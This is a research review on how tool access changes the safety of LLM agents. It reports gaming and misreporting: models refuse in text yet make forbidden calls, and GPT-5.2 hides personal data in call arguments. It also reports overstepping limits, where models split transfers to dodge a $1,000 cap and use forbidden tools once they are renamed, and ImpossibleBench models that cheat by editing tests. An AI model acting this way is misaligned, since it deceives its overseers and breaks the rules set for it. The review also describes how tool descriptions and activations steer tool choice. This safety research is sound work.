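The safety passage worked mainly by stopping models from making any calls. GPT-5.2's share of interactions without a call rose from 22% to 67%, while the safe rate among its interactions with a call rose only from 11% to 15%. DeepSeek became safer when encouraged to use tools because it used them less, and its share of interactions without a call rose from 7% to 35%. Nobody has explained why it used them less. In *Lumen-bench*, adding an instruction to refuse unethical requests cut the overall rate of harmful action from 13.64% to 2.76%.

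GPT-5.2 often attempted forbidden calls even when it refused in text. With the tool-use passage, it refused in 266 interactions and attempted a forbidden call in 211 of them (79%), compared with 7% for Claude. In some responses, GPT-5.2 wrote "[REDACTED]" in the text but put the actual personal data in the call's arguments. Even with the safety passage, 219 interactions across the six models contained both a refusal and a forbidden call.

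These cases don't all show a model contradicting itself. Cartagena and Teixeira scored only the final text, written after all calls had finished. A model could have looked up the data and then refused to reveal it, which breaks the rules but is less serious than passing the data on.

### The same model with and without tools

*The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (Yu, Carroll and Bentley, March 2026) compares the same models with and without a money-transfer tool, using the same prompts and rules. Yu, Carroll and Bentley gave Llama 3.1 70B and Mistral 7B requests to transfer money. The rules limited each transfer to $1,000 and banned splitting larger sums. The table shows how often each model attempted or completed a forbidden transfer when it had the tool.

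| Type of request | Llama 3.1 70B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 63% | 0% |
| Described as an internal adjustment | 85% | 76% |
| Requires arithmetic first | 82% | 57% |
| Claims special authority | 44% | 26% |
| Describes an emergency | 12% | 18% |

Without the tool, Llama never gave advice that broke the rules. In one example, a model refused in chat to transfer $2,000 but made two transfers of $1,000 when it had the tool. The paper's abstract reports perfect compliance in text for both models, but its results show that Mistral broke the rules in 18% of its answers to the arithmetic requests and 18% of those to the emergencies. Mistral's rate in emergencies was the same with the tool.

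The comparison can't fully separate the effect of tools from a change in what the researchers measured. A model without a transfer tool can't make a forbidden transfer, so they scored its advice instead.

*Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues, September 2026) reports how often eight open models refused the same harmful requests as the setup changed in stages. The researchers first added instructions for working as an agent, then made the relevant tools visible while telling the model to answer in prose, and finally told it to act. The table shows four of the models.

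| Model | Ordinary chat | Agent instructions, no tools | Tools visible, prose requested | Tools visible, action requested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 94% | 96% | 55% | 10% |
| Qwen3 32B | 97% | 97% | 81% | 30% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 100% | 98% | 89% | 79% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 94% | 94% | 87% | 78% |

The agent instructions alone had little effect. Refusal fell in all eight models once the tools were visible, and this drop made up 23% to 62% of the total fall. The measure also changed at this step. A judge model read the answers in the first two conditions, while software looked for relevant tool calls in the others. This change should have made the fall look smaller, because a model that gave harmful help only in prose would count as refusing in the third condition.

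### Recognizing harm and acting on it

A model might refuse less often with tools because it no longer recognizes a request as harmful. To test this, Rodríguez and colleagues subtracted the models' average activations for harmless requests from those for harmful ones to get a "harm direction". A new request's position along this direction is its harm score. Using a direction learned from ordinary chat, a harmful tool request still scored higher than a harmless one 76% to 91% of the time, depending on the model.

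The models had therefore kept most of the information about harm, but at the same harm score they refused less often with tools than in chat. Suppose a request scores 5. A model that starts refusing at 3 in chat and at 7 with tools would refuse the request in chat but carry it out with tools.

The harm score also depended on partly different neurons in chat and with tools. In all seven models with a standard architecture, switching off the neurons that contributed most to the score in chat weakened the chat score more than switching off those selected for tools. With tools, switching off the neurons selected for tools had the larger effect. The researchers tested the models without extended reasoning, which might change the result.

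Bonás, Almeida and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM*, reported in October 2026 that researchers can alter harmful tool calls through a model's activations. For each request x, they recorded the activations A(x) just before the model answered and the fraction z(x) of four responses that contained a harmful call. Within each language, they calculated:

d = average of [z(x) − z̄] A(x)

Here z̄ is the mean fraction. The result, summed over the languages and scaled to length 1, is a vector that points toward activations that tend to precede harmful calls. Adding this vector to the activations while the model runs should make such calls more common, and subtracting it should make them rarer.

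The directions often reduced harmful calls outside the setting that produced them, though unevenly. In Llama 3.1 8B, subtracting a direction reduced harmful calls by 44 percentage points in the language it came from and by 20 points in other languages. Directions from smaller models, translated into the activations of larger ones, reduced harmful calls by 35 points in Llama 3.1 70B and 8 points in Ministral 3 14B. Accuracy on legitimate tool tasks changed by less than 3 points.

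Other checks weaken the result for Llama 3.1 70B. The reduction ranged from 12 to 39 points depending on the judge model. Adding a direction calculated from shuffled labels raised harmful calls by 46.5 points, more than the 27.5 points for the translated direction. Shuffling removes the information about which requests led to harm, so the increase can't depend on it. All the directions came from prompts with tools, so the study doesn't show whether an intervention that makes a model refuse in text would also stop its calls.

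### Changing only the order, description or name

In May 2025, Faghih and colleagues gave models pairs of tools that did the same thing. When the tools' descriptions were also identical, GPT-4.1 used the first tool correctly in 80.2% of cases and the second in 13.6%. Qwen2.5-7B used the first in 76.7% and never used the second. An observer who applied the Boltzmann choice model to GPT-4.1's choices would infer that the first tool was worth ln(80.2/13.6), or about 1.8, more than the second.

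They then edited one description and tested each pair in both orders. When an added sentence called the tool the most effective for its purpose and asked the model to use it whenever possible, GPT-4.1 used that tool 78.3% of the time and the otherwise identical tool 10.5%. Claiming that a tool was "actively maintained" led to a split of 79.7% to 18.6%. A model may reasonably treat such claims as evidence about quality, but not a tool's place in the list. Since both tools led to the same outcome, neither the preference for such claims nor the preference for list position shows which outcomes the models favour.

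The effect of descriptions varies between models. *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models* (May 2026) measured how often researchers could switch a model's choice of tool by editing its activations. Adding short descriptions made no difference in five of eight models. The success rate rose from 77% to 90% in Llama 3.1 8B and fell from 97% to 90% in Gemma 3 4B, a drop of two out of the 30 tool pairs tested per model.

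Names can also affect choices between harmful and harmless actions. *PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) gave models a safe tool and a forbidden one for the same task. The safe tool always returned an error, and up to twelve messages put increasing pressure on the model to finish, for example by citing a deadline. The score is the share of scenarios in which the model used the forbidden tool at any point.

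The researchers then gave the forbidden tool a harmless-sounding name but kept its function and the explicit warnings about its consequences. In one scenario, `force_privilege_escalation_for_log_access` became `enable_direct_log_access_mode`. In these tests, published in November 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini used the forbidden tool in 15.8% of scenarios with the harmful-sounding name and 59.3% with the harmless-sounding one. In the Boltzmann model, the renaming has the same effect as raising the tool's reward by about 2.05.

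The proof about renaming doesn't rule this out, since the models had already learned associations with the names. When asked directly, the models described the forbidden tools as unsafe more than 99% of the time on average, so lack of knowledge is a poor explanation. An alarming name may act as an extra warning when the model chooses a tool. Bonás and colleagues gave the tools in *Lumen-bench* neutral names because a model could refuse to use a tool called `commit_fraud` based on its name alone.

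### Adding and removing options

*AT-AT* (October 2026) automatically improves tools using records of agents' work. It can edit tool descriptions or add new tools, but it is designed to improve performance and doesn't test what goals agents pursue.

In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) provide better evidence about values. They altered programming tasks so that the tests contradicted the written specification, and they instructed the models to stop and report flawed tests. A program could pass only by violating the specification, so they counted every pass as cheating.

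In an experiment reported in October 2025, models could submit the text `flag_for_human_intervention`, which ended the task immediately. This option reduced cheating from 54% to 9% for GPT-5 and from 49% to 12% for o3, but had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1.

The new option also let the models stop early. Without it, they had to continue for a fixed number of turns and received feedback after each failed submission. Avoiding repeated attempts probably explains only a small part of the fall in cheating, because allowing several submissions instead of one had raised the average cheating rate from 33% to 38%. But the models were also explicitly told to use the flag when they found errors, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of having the option.

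Someone inferring GPT-5's rewards when its only options were cheating and continuing to fail might conclude that it valued passing the tests above following the specification. With the flag available, it usually neither cheated nor kept failing. Its earlier choices therefore couldn't show how it ranked cheating against asking for help.

Making the tests read-only was particularly effective at reducing cheating by Claude Opus 4.1, which cheated mostly by editing them. GPT-5 and o3 used a wider range of methods, such as writing code that recognized a particular test, and read-only access didn't block these. Hiding the tests cut cheating to nearly zero but also lowered performance on ordinary tasks.

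### Training with tools

Nearly all of these experiments used fully trained models, so they show how a schema affects behaviour at the time of use, but not how training with that schema would change the model. Cartagena and Teixeira suggest that safety training has mostly rewarded good text, so refusals carry over only partly to tool calls. Rodríguez and colleagues say they can't tell from their results which stage of training caused the difference.

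Zhong and colleagues found that models generally cheated more when they used a full set of tools than in a simpler set-up. They suspect this is because developers had trained the models mainly with tools. On the larger software tasks, tools also improved honest performance, so the models may just have been better at cheating with them. On the shorter problems, most models cheated more with tools even when their honest performance fell, which is harder to explain by skill.

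In a small experiment in *PRISM*, Bonás and colleagues fine-tuned three versions of Qwen3.5-9B on harmful responses that a compressed copy of the model had given to *Lumen-bench* requests. They then tested the versions on 400 tasks from another benchmark, in which tools ran in simulated environments. The original model acted unsafely in 28.5% of the tasks, and the fine-tuned versions did so 13 percentage points more often on average. Training on harmful calls with one set of tools therefore affected behaviour with another. Testing whether the call format mattered would require the same crossed design as for advice and code, with prose and tool calls as the two formats.
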